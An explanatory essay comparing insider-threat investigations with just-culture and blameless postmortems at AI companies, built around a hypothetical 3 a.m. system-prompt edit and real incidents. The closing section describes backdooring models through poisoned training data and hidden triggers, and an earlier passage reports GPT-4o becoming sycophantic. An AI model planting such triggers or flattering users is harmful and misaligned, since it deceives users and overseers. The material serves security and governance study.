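# Insider-Threat Investigation and Just Culture in the Handling of Incidents at AI Companies

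## Two ways of investigating a failure at an AI company

When an AI system fails, the cause may lie inside the company that built it. An employee may have sabotaged the system or changed it carelessly, or a process gap (a missing or weak check) may have let an ordinary action cause harm. Companies have two established ways of investigating such failures. In a suspect investigation, investigators treat named or unnamed staff as possible wrongdoers and gather evidence for discipline or prosecution. In a learning investigation, they try to prevent a recurrence without assigning guilt.

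Suspect investigations come from security work on insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access harms the organisation, on purpose or by accident. Learning investigations come from safety work and often accompany a just culture, in which an employer punishes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts but not honest mistakes.

A hypothetical case shows where the two approaches conflict. At 3 a.m., someone using an engineer's account changes a company chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions its model receives before any user's message, without review. The chatbot begins to give harmful answers, users complain, and a colleague on night duty restores the old prompt. By 8 a.m., the managers have a log entry with the engineer's name on it but do not know who made the edit or why. The engineer may have wanted to do damage, or may have been fixing another complaint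 and skipped the review to save time. Someone else may have had the password. An automated coding tool may have made the edit while running under the engineer's account.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a night much like this in May 2025. Its chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the company put this down to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., and added that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. Both phrases describe a missing approval. Neither settles whether the person meant harm.

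### How a change reaches a deployed model

Staff can change a chatbot's behaviour at several points, which differ in how quickly a change takes effect and how many people are needed to make it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents within the AI system into training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompts, and scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes text between the user, the model and its tools.

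Editing the system prompt is the fastest way to change a model's behavior. The prompt is plain text, so an edit needs no training, can reach users almost at once, and can be made by one person. In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed a prompt change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025).

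Review does not make a prompt edit safe, either. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its programming tool Claude Code that capped the length of the model's replies. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the line. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing prompt lines one at a time, and found that the line lowered performance by 3% on one test. Anthropic took it out four days after shipping it.

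Changes to training data and training code take longer to reach users than prompt edits and involve more people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. They then score the model's own answers with a set of reward signals and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Tests, expert trials and a small release to some users come before the full launch. In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes in one update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good separately. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, became markedly sycophantic. OpenAI could reduce the sycophancy quickly with a prompt edit late on a Sunday night,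 but the return to the older model, which began on the Monday, took about 24 hours.

Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. In a running service they are files on a server, and anyone who can write to those files can alter or replace the model without training anything. California's law SB 53, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification of them, as a "critical safety incident" if death or bodily injury results.

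Release packaging comes last, when staff bundle the finished software for customers. A mistake here can do harm even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. In March 2026, a Claude Code release included around 500,000 lines of Anthropic's internal source code across roughly 1,900 files. The company told Fortune (2026) that the cause was "human error, not a security breach". According to ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*, Boris Cherny, who created the tool, traced the leak to a deployment step that staff still did by hand.

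It has become harder to say who made a change on any of these routes. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, describes a team where product managers now write a lot of code and Claude helps with every change by default. Fung says that asking who made a change "is no longer sufficient". The name on the 3 a.m. edit could therefore belong to someone who wrote all of it or to someone who accepted an AI's suggestion without reading it fully.

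### What an audit log records and omits

An audit log automatically records who did what on a computer system. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, a page on a control from the US standards institute NIST, lists what each entry must establish: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre is more specific, recommending timestamps ideally to the millisecond, a device identifier, network addresses and, where appropriate, the user ID and the command.

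With records like these, the company can show that someone logged in to the engineer's account, from a particular laptop and network address, ran a command that replaced the prompt at 3 a.m. If the laptop is the engineer's own, a stolen password is a less likely explanation. But neither list has a field for motive, and the entry would not show whether the engineer knew the review rule or had heard from a colleague that nobody follows it at night.

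Some of this may survive in other records. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve technical data and organisational context, including approval and escalation pathways and changes to the design after release, because these may show whether a procedural gap contributed. Ezell and colleagues want a change log for every new model version and full records of the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic, by their account, kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the companies store nothing. If the managers spend a month deciding how to proceed, some of the harmful answers may no longer exist.

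Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people had reported 38.3% of them. A company that wants to understand the 3 a.m. change will need people to talk, and the two kinds of inquiry try to get them to do so in nearly opposite ways.

### The case as a suspect investigation

If the managers fear sabotage, they tell only the security team, a lawyer and perhaps one executive, following the need-to-know rule that information goes only to people whose work requires it. The investigators quietly copy the logs, the engineer's messages and the history of the prompt file, because a guilty engineer who hears of the inquiry could delete evidence.

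The engineer is the last to hear about the investigation. DLA Piper's *Conducting the investigation* (2024), a law firm's guide that deals mainly with Canadian practice, advises investigators to finish reviewing the documents before they interview anyone, if circumstances allow. It also advises them to usually interview the people under suspicion last, so that they can put all the relevant facts to them. A special agent in the New Mexico attorney general's office gives much the same reason in Fraud Magazine (2019): "I want to learn as much as possible before confronting the suspect." Investigators may still hold early background talks with people who can explain how a system works, which in this case would mean whoever runs the tool for publishing prompts. If two witnesses are close, DLA Piper suggests interviewing them back to back or at the same time so that they cannot compare notes.

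The Journal of Accountancy advises that investigators should give an honest reason for an interview but need not disclose a concern about fraud. One of its sample reasons is a study to improve a process. This is sensible advice for catching a fraudster, but it is awkward for a company that also runs real process studies, because an employee who knows of the practice has reason to wonder whether a process interview is really a fraud investigation.

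Practitioners of this method acknowledge that it can make witnesses less candid. DLA Piper warns that recording an interview on audio or video may have this effect. Employees may also hold back after hearing the formal caution, common in the United States, that the lawyer in the room represents only the company and that the company may pass on what they tell the lawyer.

Insider-threat investigation is fairly young as an organised discipline. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published the first version of its *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* in 2005. The field defines insider threats broadly. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers carelessness and accidents as well as intentional acts. The engineer therefore falls within the security team's remit even if the edit was an honest mistake.

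### The case as a learning investigation

If the managers assume the engineer made a mistake, somebody talks to the engineer that same morning, when the details are easier to remember than they would be three weeks later. The engineer can explain what problem the edit was meant to solve, what was on the screen and why no review step stopped the edit. The investigator then writes a timeline and circulates it widely so that people from other teams can correct it and add what they saw. The whole company, and sometimes the public, can read the final review.

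Software engineers call such a review a blameless postmortem. The phrase comes from a post on the engineering blog of Etsy, the online marketplace, according to a comment the post's author left under *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*. In Google's *Postmortem Culture*, the reviewer assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had, because people who fear punishment hide problems. Google also advises teams to decide beforehand which events call for a postmortem. Its examples include a rollback by the engineer on duty and a monitoring failure, and the 3 a.m. change would qualify on both counts.

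AI companies publish reviews of this kind. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems names nobody who wrote or approved the faulty changes, and it ends by describing new tools for reviewing and auditing prompt edits. OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had said before launch that the sycophantic model "felt" slightly off, and that the company launched it anyway because the test results looked good. OpenAI knew about this unease, which an audit log would not have recorded, because the testers had spoken up. Still, both companies were reviewing changes they had knowingly shipped, so neither had to consider whether an employee had meant harm.

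xAI handled its February 2025 incident differently. Babuschkin wrote in public that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", as Fortune reported. He described the change as a well-meant one, and yet colleagues may well have been able to work out whom he meant. Cherny took the other line after the source code leak, and wrote in a public post on X that "it's never an individual's fault". As a way to get people talking, that works. It cannot be literally true of every incident, because some people do commit sabotage. A blameless reviewer starts from good faith as a premise, and is badly placed to discover that it was missing.

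| | Suspect investigation | Learning investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Establish who did it and whether they deserve punishment | Prevent a recurrence |
| Treatment of staff | Possible wrongdoers; the engineer speaks last | Witnesses in good faith; the engineer speaks first |
| Flow of information | A small circle, on a need-to-know basis | A timeline that circulates widely, often a public review |
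| Standard of proof | Enough to survive a disciplinary hearing or, in a criminal case, to leave no reasonable doubt | Enough to make a repair worth doing |
| End product | A confidential file that supports discipline, prosecution or clearance | A postmortem and a list of repairs |

An insider-threat investigation needs much stronger proof than a just-culture review. OpenAI wrote that its training changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy, and it could reasonably add new tests on that basis, but dismissing an employee on such uncertain evidence would be unfair.

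### Why the choice comes too early

The managers have to pick an approach at eight in the morning. The right choice depends mainly on what the engineer intended, and they are opening the inquiry partly to find that out. A wrong guess wastes time and can also spoil the inquiry they should have opened.

Suppose the company opens a learning investigation and the engineer turns out to be a saboteur. By then the engineer has read the timeline and knows which records exist. Colleagues have read it too, and can no longer easily separate what they remember from what they read. If the company promised that nothing said would count against anyone, it has created protected testimony, which means a rule or law limits how statements can later be used against the speaker, and it may have lost its best evidence. Even without such a promise, there is a legal risk. DLA Piper notes that a court may exclude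 some of what an employee said from a later prosecution if the company already thought they had probably committed an offence and interviewed them without offering an independent lawyer.

The opposite error is to open a suspect investigation into an honest mistake. Weeks may go by before anyone asks the one person who could have explained the edit in ten minutes. The team that runs the prompt tool is outside the small circle of people who know about the investigation, so it may not learn that its review step is easy to skip, and someone else can skip it tomorrow. The story usually gets out, and staff conclude that a log entry with their name on it makes them a suspect. Managers cannot easily repair this by announcing afterwards that they only wanted to learn. The harm can be greater than that of botching one case against a saboteur, because frightened staff may keep quiet about the next several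 failures, most of which may have nothing to do with sabotage.

The company can safely restore the old prompt and copy the logs before they expire without committing to either approach. It has to choose between them when it decides whether to talk to the engineer now or later. A culpability test uses a fixed series of questions to classify an act as sabotage, recklessness, rule-breaking or honest error. Managers cannot use one to make this choice, because several of the answers have to come from the engineer.

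## Just culture: which conduct is excused and which is punished

In 1997 James Reason, a British psychologist who studied large industrial and transport accidents, published a one-page culpability test. He opposed both punishing every error and forgiving everything. Lord Denning, an English judge, had come close to the first policy in 1978, when he ruled that a single lapse can justify dismissal in some highly skilled jobs. Reason replied in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that all pilots and control room operators are fallible, so employers who followed this rule would eventually have to sack them all. He also doubted that the workforce would respect a policy of forgiving everything, because people on the front line usually know which colleagues are reckless, and seeing them go unpunished is bad for morale.

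A just culture is Reason's position between the two. Staff can expect trust, and even rewards, for reporting what went wrong, and they know which conduct their employer considers unacceptable. The American Nurses Association, in *Just Culture*, credits David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, with first using the term in 2001, but Reason's earlier chapter has a section on how to build a just culture.

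### Reason's decision tree

Investigators apply the tree after an accident or a near miss, to one unsafe act at a time. They first ask whether the person intended the act and whether they intended the result. Someone who intended both has probably committed sabotage or another crime, which Reason thought an organisation could probably not deal with internally. Most people intended the act but not the result, or did not intend the act at all, as when someone hits the wrong switch, and for these people investigators go on to the tree's next questions.

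The investigators ask whether the person had taken alcohol or drugs and, if so, whether a medical condition explains it. Reason's example is a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi in 1975. The co-pilot misheard "seven five zero zero" as "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet below the airfield. The crew came out of cloud a little more than 200 feet above the ground, and the captain reacted in time. The co-pilot had picked up a tapeworm on holiday and was treating it with unauthorised drugs that cause drowsiness. Reason calls this reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for fun.

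Next, investigators ask whether the person knowingly broke a safety procedure. If so, they examine the procedure. If it was correct and staff could find, understand and follow it, then breaking it may have been reckless, which in law means taking a deliberate and unjustifiable risk. If the procedure was wrong or unworkable, the problem lies more with the organisation. James Reason suggests that a "jury" of the person's peers might decide which it was.

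If a person did not knowingly break a rule, investigators apply the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. They imagine someone with similar qualifications and experience in the person's place, seeing events as they looked at the time. If that substitute would probably have done the same, blame is pointless. Investigators can also ask the person's colleagues whether they could be sure of not making the same error.

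A person can fail the substitution test and still escape blame. A technician's faulty wiring helped cause the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London, and a properly trained colleague would not have worked that way. But the technician was hardworking and largely self-taught, and nobody had trained or supervised him adequately, so Reason attributes the error to the system. Investigators consider negligence only when they find no such excuse. If a person passes the test, investigators check for a history of unsafe acts. Such a history does not make the latest error more blameworthy, but it may mean the person needs training or a different job.

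In Reason's account, sabotage and recreational drug use are culpable. He places self-medication, knowing violations and possible negligence in a grey area that calls for careful judgement. He considers the remaining unsafe acts blameless and estimates that they make up "perhaps 90 per cent or more" of the total, citing experience but no count.

Suppose the engineer who edited the prompt at 3 a.m. was sober, knew the review rule and only wanted to stop users complaining. The verdict then depends on whether the engineer could have followed the rule. If a reviewer was on call and the engineer didn't bother to wake them, the edit may have been reckless. If nobody could approve a change before nine, the company had left the engineer to choose between breaking the rule and letting the users' problem continue. The substitution test matters less here, because Reason meant it mainly for people who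 didn't knowingly break a rule.

### Marx's categories

Most of Marx's work concerns the grey area between excused and punished conduct. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, uses four labels for conduct that people tend to blame: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. A negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed, whereas a reckless person sees a serious and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway.

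The categories overlap, as one of Marx's examples shows. A phlebotomist has annoyed a patient by turning on bright lights. She knows she must label the blood tubes at the bedside, but she wants to turn the lights off quickly, so she labels them at the nurses' station instead. There she also picks up and labels a tube that a nurse has just put down. The patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. Marx counts this as error, negligence and a knowing violation, but not as recklessness, because the phlebotomist saw no serious risk in what she was doing.

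Marx is much harder on a technologist who forges a colleague's initials on a safety check to avoid speaking to a supervisor she dislikes. She sends out the right blood and nobody is harmed, but he still treats her conduct as the worst of his cases because she knew what the check was for.

Many employers would have judged these two the other way round. Parkland Hospital in Dallas used to give nurses points for each medication error, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. A patient's death added 70 points, and an error without harm added 5. A well-meaning nurse could therefore lose her job over one fatal mistake. Marx estimated that an intoxicated nurse who happened to hurt nobody might get 10 to 20 points, which meant coaching or a written warning.

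Marx also has doubts about punishing every knowing violation. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing breach of company policy. Most of these breaches had become habits, and staff did not realise how much risk they added. If an employer punishes them all, staff will report that they followed the procedure, and the employer will never hear about the habit. The airline's figure also makes Reason's 90% look optimistic, though both numbers can be right because one mishap may contain several unsafe acts. Even so, a lot of ordinary conduct must fall in the grey area.

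The three-part division now associated with Marx came later. *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on the US government patient safety site PSNet, separates human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. Drifting over the speed limit without noticing is human error. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have justified to themselves, such as skipping the second check of a patient's identity because they know who the patient is. Marx would respond to it with coaching and better system design. His example of recklessness is the drunk driver, whom he would punish whether or not anybody got hurt. This version is easier to use than the four overlapping labels, but it has no separate class for someone who wants to do harm.

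### The definition in European law

Just culture is a legal term in European aviation. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) excuses front-line staff for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for destructive acts, gross negligence or "wilful violations". The experience and training standard resembles the substitution test, since both compare a person's conduct with what one could expect of someone similar.

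The phrase "wilful violations" in the definition is broad enough to cover the phlebotomist's shortcut and most of the airline mechanics' habits. Lawmakers chose narrower exceptions for the article that protects staff who report incidents. An employee loses that protection for "wilful misconduct", or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional care. A mechanic with an ordinary bad habit would probably keep the protection, even though the habit seems to be a wilful violation under the definition.

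| Conduct | Reason's tree (1997) | Marx's three classes (2007) | EU aviation law (2014) | Blameless postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest slip or mistake | Blameless if a comparable colleague might have done the same | Human error; no punishment | No punishment | No punishment |
| Knowing shortcut, no harm expected | Depends on whether the rule was workable | At-risk behaviour; coaching | Unclear | No punishment |
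| Conscious disregard of a serious risk | Possible recklessness; a matter for judgement | Reckless behaviour; punishment | Punishment allowed | No category |
| Intended harm | Severe sanctions, possibly from a court | No separate class | Punishment allowed | No category |

### How the blameless postmortem differs

John Allspaw's 2012 post introduced Etsy's blameless postmortems, and he later republished it on his own site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He presents the blameless postmortem as a way of having a just culture, and many engineers now use the two terms interchangeably. But investigators who follow Reason judge whether the person was at fault, and sometimes decide that they were. At Etsy, an engineer gives a detailed account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed, "without fear of punishment or retribution", and nobody makes that judgment. Allspaw first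 says that this doesn't let everyone off the hook, and then says "Well, maybe." Engineers do have to help prevent the next failure, and he finds that most of them are glad to.

Allspaw reasons that an action must have made sense to the person at the time, or they would not have taken it. This is also true of saboteurs. He then quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says accidents happen because people believe that the bad result is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that their goal is well worth the risk. None of these explanations covers someone who wants the bad result, as a saboteur does.

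Google's 2016 book on site reliability has the same blind spot, since its incident reviewers assume good intentions throughout. Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes, and who limited the damage by rolling it back at once. Colleagues awarded the engineer two small cash bonuses, and an audience of thousands applauded at a company meeting. Such recognition is an excellent way to encourage other engineers to admit their mistakes. Anthropic took a similar approach when it refused to fault anyone for its source code leak.

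### Whether leniency makes systems safer

Advocates of just culture and of blameless postmortems make much the same argument. People who fear punishment keep quiet or leave out details. Managers then do not learn how the work is really done, so they cannot repair the weak points, and the same person or somebody else repeats the error. Punishment does little to prevent honest mistakes, because nobody decides to make them. An organisation that excuses honest mistakes should therefore be safer than one that punishes them, provided that managers act on what they hear.

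The evidence that fear keeps people from reporting errors is suggestive but not conclusive. Lucian Leape, a professor at the Harvard School of Public Health, told a congressional subcommittee that hospital reporting systems picked up only 2 to 3% of major errors. Marx, who cites the figure, attributes it to a punitive workplace and to the belief that errors show personal carelessness. But the figure describes hospitals in general, and there is no group of lenient hospitals to compare it with. According to Reason, staff are also put off by the extra work and by the suspicion that nobody will act on the report.

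Reporting rose under two aviation schemes that limited punishment. Pilots in the United States can avoid a penalty for some inadvertent violations by reporting them to NASA. The scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early days, after 1976, and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. British Airways promised its crews that it would consider discipline only where no reasonably prudent employee with the same training would have acted as they did, which is close to a substitution test. Reports to the airline more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reports in its two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995.

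Reason concludes that the formula seems to work. It may, but neither scheme had a comparison group of pilots without the promise, and air traffic was growing in these years. British Airways also required its crews to file the reports, so part of the increase could be better compliance with that rule. The airline graded the risks itself, and a fall in serious reports does not necessarily mean a fall in serious events, let alone in accidents.

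A smaller episode at British Airways is better evidence of how fear affects reporting. The airline's ordinary incident reports named the crew, and they covered technical matters better than human ones. In 1992 the airline added a voluntary questionnaire about the human side of each incident, promising to keep the answers confidential and to destroy the form after processing. It received 550 usable replies in the first year. The pilots evidently had more to tell, although the new form also included questions that the old one had not.

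Only one study in Reason's chapter measured how reporting affects accident rates, and its results are less encouraging. When a Swedish workplace scheme invited staff to report incidents, they suggested more improvements, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, participants were also trained to recognise and interpret critical incidents. Injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents remained as frequent as before. Reason takes this to mean that people need a clear idea of what counts as an incident. One could as easily conclude that reports alone do not prevent many accidents. The study mainly concerned injuries to individual workers, which reporting may affect differently from failures of large systems, and it did not test the effect of leniency.

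Reason's boldest evidence comes from comparing airlines. In 1995, passengers on the worst carriers were 42 times as likely to be in a fatal accident as those on the best (1 in 260,000 against 1 in 11 million), although the carriers flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributes most of the difference to safety culture, but national wealth and company resources could account for a good deal of it, as he partly concedes. Safety culture also includes much more than leniency towards mistakes.

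There is even less evidence from software. Google is confident that its investment in postmortems has led to fewer outages, but publishes no figures to show it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI developers from older disasters. It reports a similar gap in the research on psychological safety, which exists when people can admit mistakes without fear of retaliation. Researchers have measured its effect on productivity and profit more often than its effect on safety.

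The American Law Institute, in its commentary on a model criminal code, argued that people who know they may be punished for carelessness have an additional motive to take care. Marx quotes this passage fairly and answers that aviation and workplace safety programmes achieved "tremendous reductions in adverse events" by letting people come forward, but he gives no numbers. On this evidence, leniency is a sensible way to find out what happened, but its effect on accident rates remains largely unproven. Finding out may be reason enough for leniency at a company that does not know why somebody changed a prompt at 3 a.m.

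### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher whose work influenced Allspaw, has asked who gets to draw the line between an honest mistake and a culpable act. Every answer in Reason's tree is somebody's judgement, even though the tree looks mechanical. For example, the manager who wrote the review rule for prompts is likely to judge it workable.

How people judge a lapse can also depend on who committed it. Marx told PSNet about a survey tool that asks hospital staff about the same lapse in hand hygiene by a nurse and by a doctor. Staff had "radically different views" of what accountability should look like for each. People who judge an act afterwards also know how it ended. Braun (2026), in *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure*, a set of slides for space engineers, warns that hindsight makes it easy to spot the critical piece of data that nobody could pick out at the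 time.

One answer to Dekker is to let colleagues judge. Reason proposes a jury of peers, Allspaw relies on front-line engineers to tell managers which conduct is acceptable, and Braun thinks that only someone who knows the messiness of a system first-hand can assess what went wrong in it. But colleagues share bad habits. Marx estimates that doctors on their rounds follow hand hygiene standards only about half the time, and hospitals have come to accept this. A jury of such doctors would excuse almost anyone who broke those standards. Marx thinks that local culture ultimately decides what counts as reckless, and that a hospital can change this only by enforcing a new standard consistently.

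European law requires each aviation company to consult staff representatives before it adopts internal rules on just culture. Each country must also name a body to oversee the protection of people who report incidents, and that body may ask to review the rules first. In Luxembourg, according to the Directorate of Civil Aviation's *Just Culture Body*, staff can bring alleged violations to a dedicated body. Employees there can therefore challenge an employer who draws the line between excused and punished conduct unfairly, but the line can still differ from place to place. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a student thesis at Lund University, concluded that a common European understanding of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is an unrealistic hope. An AI company that wanted similar safeguards would have to write its own, preferably before an incident, so that managers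 do not write them with a particular employee in mind.

### Malice that looks like good faith

In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had planted it after about two years of useful work on the project, during which they became a maintainer. A blameless postmortem would find that the project depended on an overstretched volunteer and that nobody routinely compared the release files with the public source code. But a reviewer who assumed good intentions throughout would miss the most urgent point, that the backdoor was deliberate and all of Jia Tan's other contributions need checking.

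Defenders of blamelessness can reply that they never meant to include attackers. *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, by Adkins, Valchev and colleagues at Google, recommends blameless postmortems for break-ins as well as outages, and Google's reliability and security teams use the same incident management frameworks. In the paper's example, a team finds an intruder in the company's systems and worries about blame because it had failed to install security patches the month before. The leniency is meant only for the team. This approach is reasonable as long as the attacker is an outsider, but Jia Tan was a maintainer, someone whose good faith a reviewer would take for granted.

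Reason's tree suits such a case better because investigators ask at the start whether the person intended harm. They still need evidence of intent besides the person's own account, since a saboteur can call the act a mistake.

People without malice may also have reasons to mislead investigators. A pilot who likes cutting corners does not want to crash, but may accept a higher risk of crashing than the airline would. A just culture deliberately keeps dismissal possible, so if the truth could get the pilot dismissed, the pilot has a motive to hide it. Marx saw this difficulty in aviation, where airlines and regulators had introduced so many partial amnesties that, as Reason quotes him, "the individual employee needs to be a lawyer" to know whether it is safe to come forward. A fully blameless process would remove the motive to lie but also leave the pilot flying. Under either approach, the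 airline cannot both get an honest account and dismiss the pilot, unless investigators can establish the facts without the pilot's help.

### Whether a company can install a culture

Reason deliberately used the word "engineering" in his chapter title. He thought managers can hardly change what adults value but can change what they do at work, and that a safety culture grows out of such practices. Adkins and colleagues likewise write that a team culture "can be explicitly designed, implemented, and maintained".

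Kroll and colleagues, crediting the sociologist Susan Silbey, think engineers go wrong when they treat culture like an operating system that one can install. A culture may allow a junior employee to overrule a senior one for safety reasons. Whether the decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already accepted that it will sometimes take a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe, and adopting a postmortem template does not ensure that it has.

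The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Kroll and colleagues admire one practice that Google's engineers built deliberately. Under an "error budget", leaders agree in advance how much failure a service may have, and engineers can delay new features once the service reaches that limit. Leaders can usually still overrule them, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a postmortem. Kroll and colleagues attribute its success more to the leaders' commitment in advance than to the calculation.

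A promise of leniency needs the same kind of commitment and is easy to break. Two specialists who helped run the NASA and British Airways schemes, quoted by Reason, warn that disciplining a single person over a report could stop useful reports from coming in, even after many years of success. An AI company could quickly copy Google's template, but it would still have to keep the promise when an engineer admits to an expensive mistake and the executives are angry.

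## Insider-threat investigation: how staff are examined as possible suspects

A company that promises leniency for honest mistakes still has to deal with the few employees who mean harm, and it usually gives that job to its security team. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020), written for such teams, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including contractors and former employees.

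The insider threat includes unintended harm, which CISA divides into negligence and accident. Negligent insiders know the security rules and ignore them, for instance by holding a secure door open for a stranger or putting off a software update. Accidental insiders make mistakes, such as emailing a confidential document to the wrong address or clicking a link in a fraudulent message. Intentional insiders may act for money or out of a grievance, and some work with outsiders.

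These labels do not match those used in just culture. An engineer who skipped the prompt review to stop users complaining would be a negligent insider in CISA's scheme. Under Marx's 2007 categories, the same act is probably at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching. CISA's broad definition is useful for prevention, because a limit on bulk file copying stops careless staff as well as spies. It is less useful after an incident, when a team trained to catch spies also has to handle staff who made mistakes such as mistyping an address.

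### The steps of an inquiry

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute published the seventh edition of its handbook, now called the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, in 2022. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025) covers all kinds of cybersecurity incidents. Neither prescribes a fixed sequence for investigating an employee, but together with CISA's guide they support roughly the following one.

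An inquiry may start with a worried colleague, a routine check, or software that compares employees' behaviour with a normal baseline, as Carnegie Mellon recommends. Such software will mostly flag innocent people, because saboteurs are rare. Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are malicious, and that the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 50 innocent people and 4 or 5 guilty ones. An alert is therefore a poor reason to accuse anyone, though it does justify looking further.

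A small team then takes over. Carnegie Mellon recommends that companies form it in advance from the security, IT, legal and personnel departments, and keep each inquiry confidential. Confidentiality protects the evidence and the privacy of employees who may be innocent, and it limits the risk of a defamation claim. Courts in the United States and Britain generally give employers some protection when they share an honest suspicion with people who need to know, but an employer can lose that protection by telling the whole office.

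The team's first practical task is to preserve evidence. NIST asks responders to protect the integrity and provenance of the data they collect, and to record their own actions. In the 3 a.m. case, the team could copy the engineer's messages from the company's servers and stop the logs from expiring, all without touching the laptop. For each copy they would compute a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the file. Working covertly also gives a saboteur no time to invent an innocent explanation that fits the records.

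During a covert investigation, the engineer will notice if the team cuts off their access, but a saboteur who keeps access can act again. One solution is to require a second approval for every prompt edit by anyone, which protects the system without accusing a particular person.

Next, the investigators build a timeline from the logs and devices and try to rule out other explanations, such as a stolen password. Lawyers check what the company may search, especially on a personal phone. The personnel department can say whether the engineer has resigned or had a dispute with a manager. This background can suggest a motive, but it can also mislead, because many people who argue with their managers never sabotage anything.

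Investigators then conduct the interviews, usually leaving the suspect until last. Questioning witnesses separately prevents them from coordinating their stories and keeps one witness's confident memory from replacing another's vague one. Afterwards the company may clear the engineer, discipline them or refer the matter to the police. If it refers the matter, the company loses some control, because the police and prosecutors then decide when to search, make arrests and make information public.

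This secrecy partly conflicts with NIST's advice that responders establish the root cause of an incident and share lessons as soon as they find them, instead of waiting until the recovery is over. A team could follow both kinds of advice by telling the engineers who maintain the prompt tool that its review step is easy to skip, without saying how it found out, though in a small company the engineers might guess how.

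### Why AI companies worry about insiders

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has accused an intern of sabotaging the training of its models. Two research reports from 2026 explain why companies expect more such cases, and more serious ones. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists insiders among four groups that might tamper with an advanced model, along with states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. It distinguishes sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model perform worse, which ordinary performance tests can usually reveal. Subversion gives a model hidden behaviour that serves the attacker, such as writing insecure code whenever a secret phrase appears.

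Subversion is the greater worry for investigators because the evidence can be very hard to detect. An attacker can hide the behaviour in the training data, which leaves no code for a reviewer to find. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic staff in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An employee with access to the training data could probably add that many unnoticed, but the same finding means outsiders can also attempt it by publishing poisoned documents online.

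Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a fictional attack in which Chinese operatives steal the login details of several engineers at an AI company. In a real attack of this kind, the logs would list the intruders' actions under the names of innocent employees. Banerjee and Aarne recommend insider threat programmes, tighter access controls and logs that nobody can alter, but making the logs unalterable would not correct those names.

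*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) examines what employees could do with models that the public does not have. Anthropic staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before its announcement in April 2026. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters. A malicious employee could use such a model to do more damage, or steal it.

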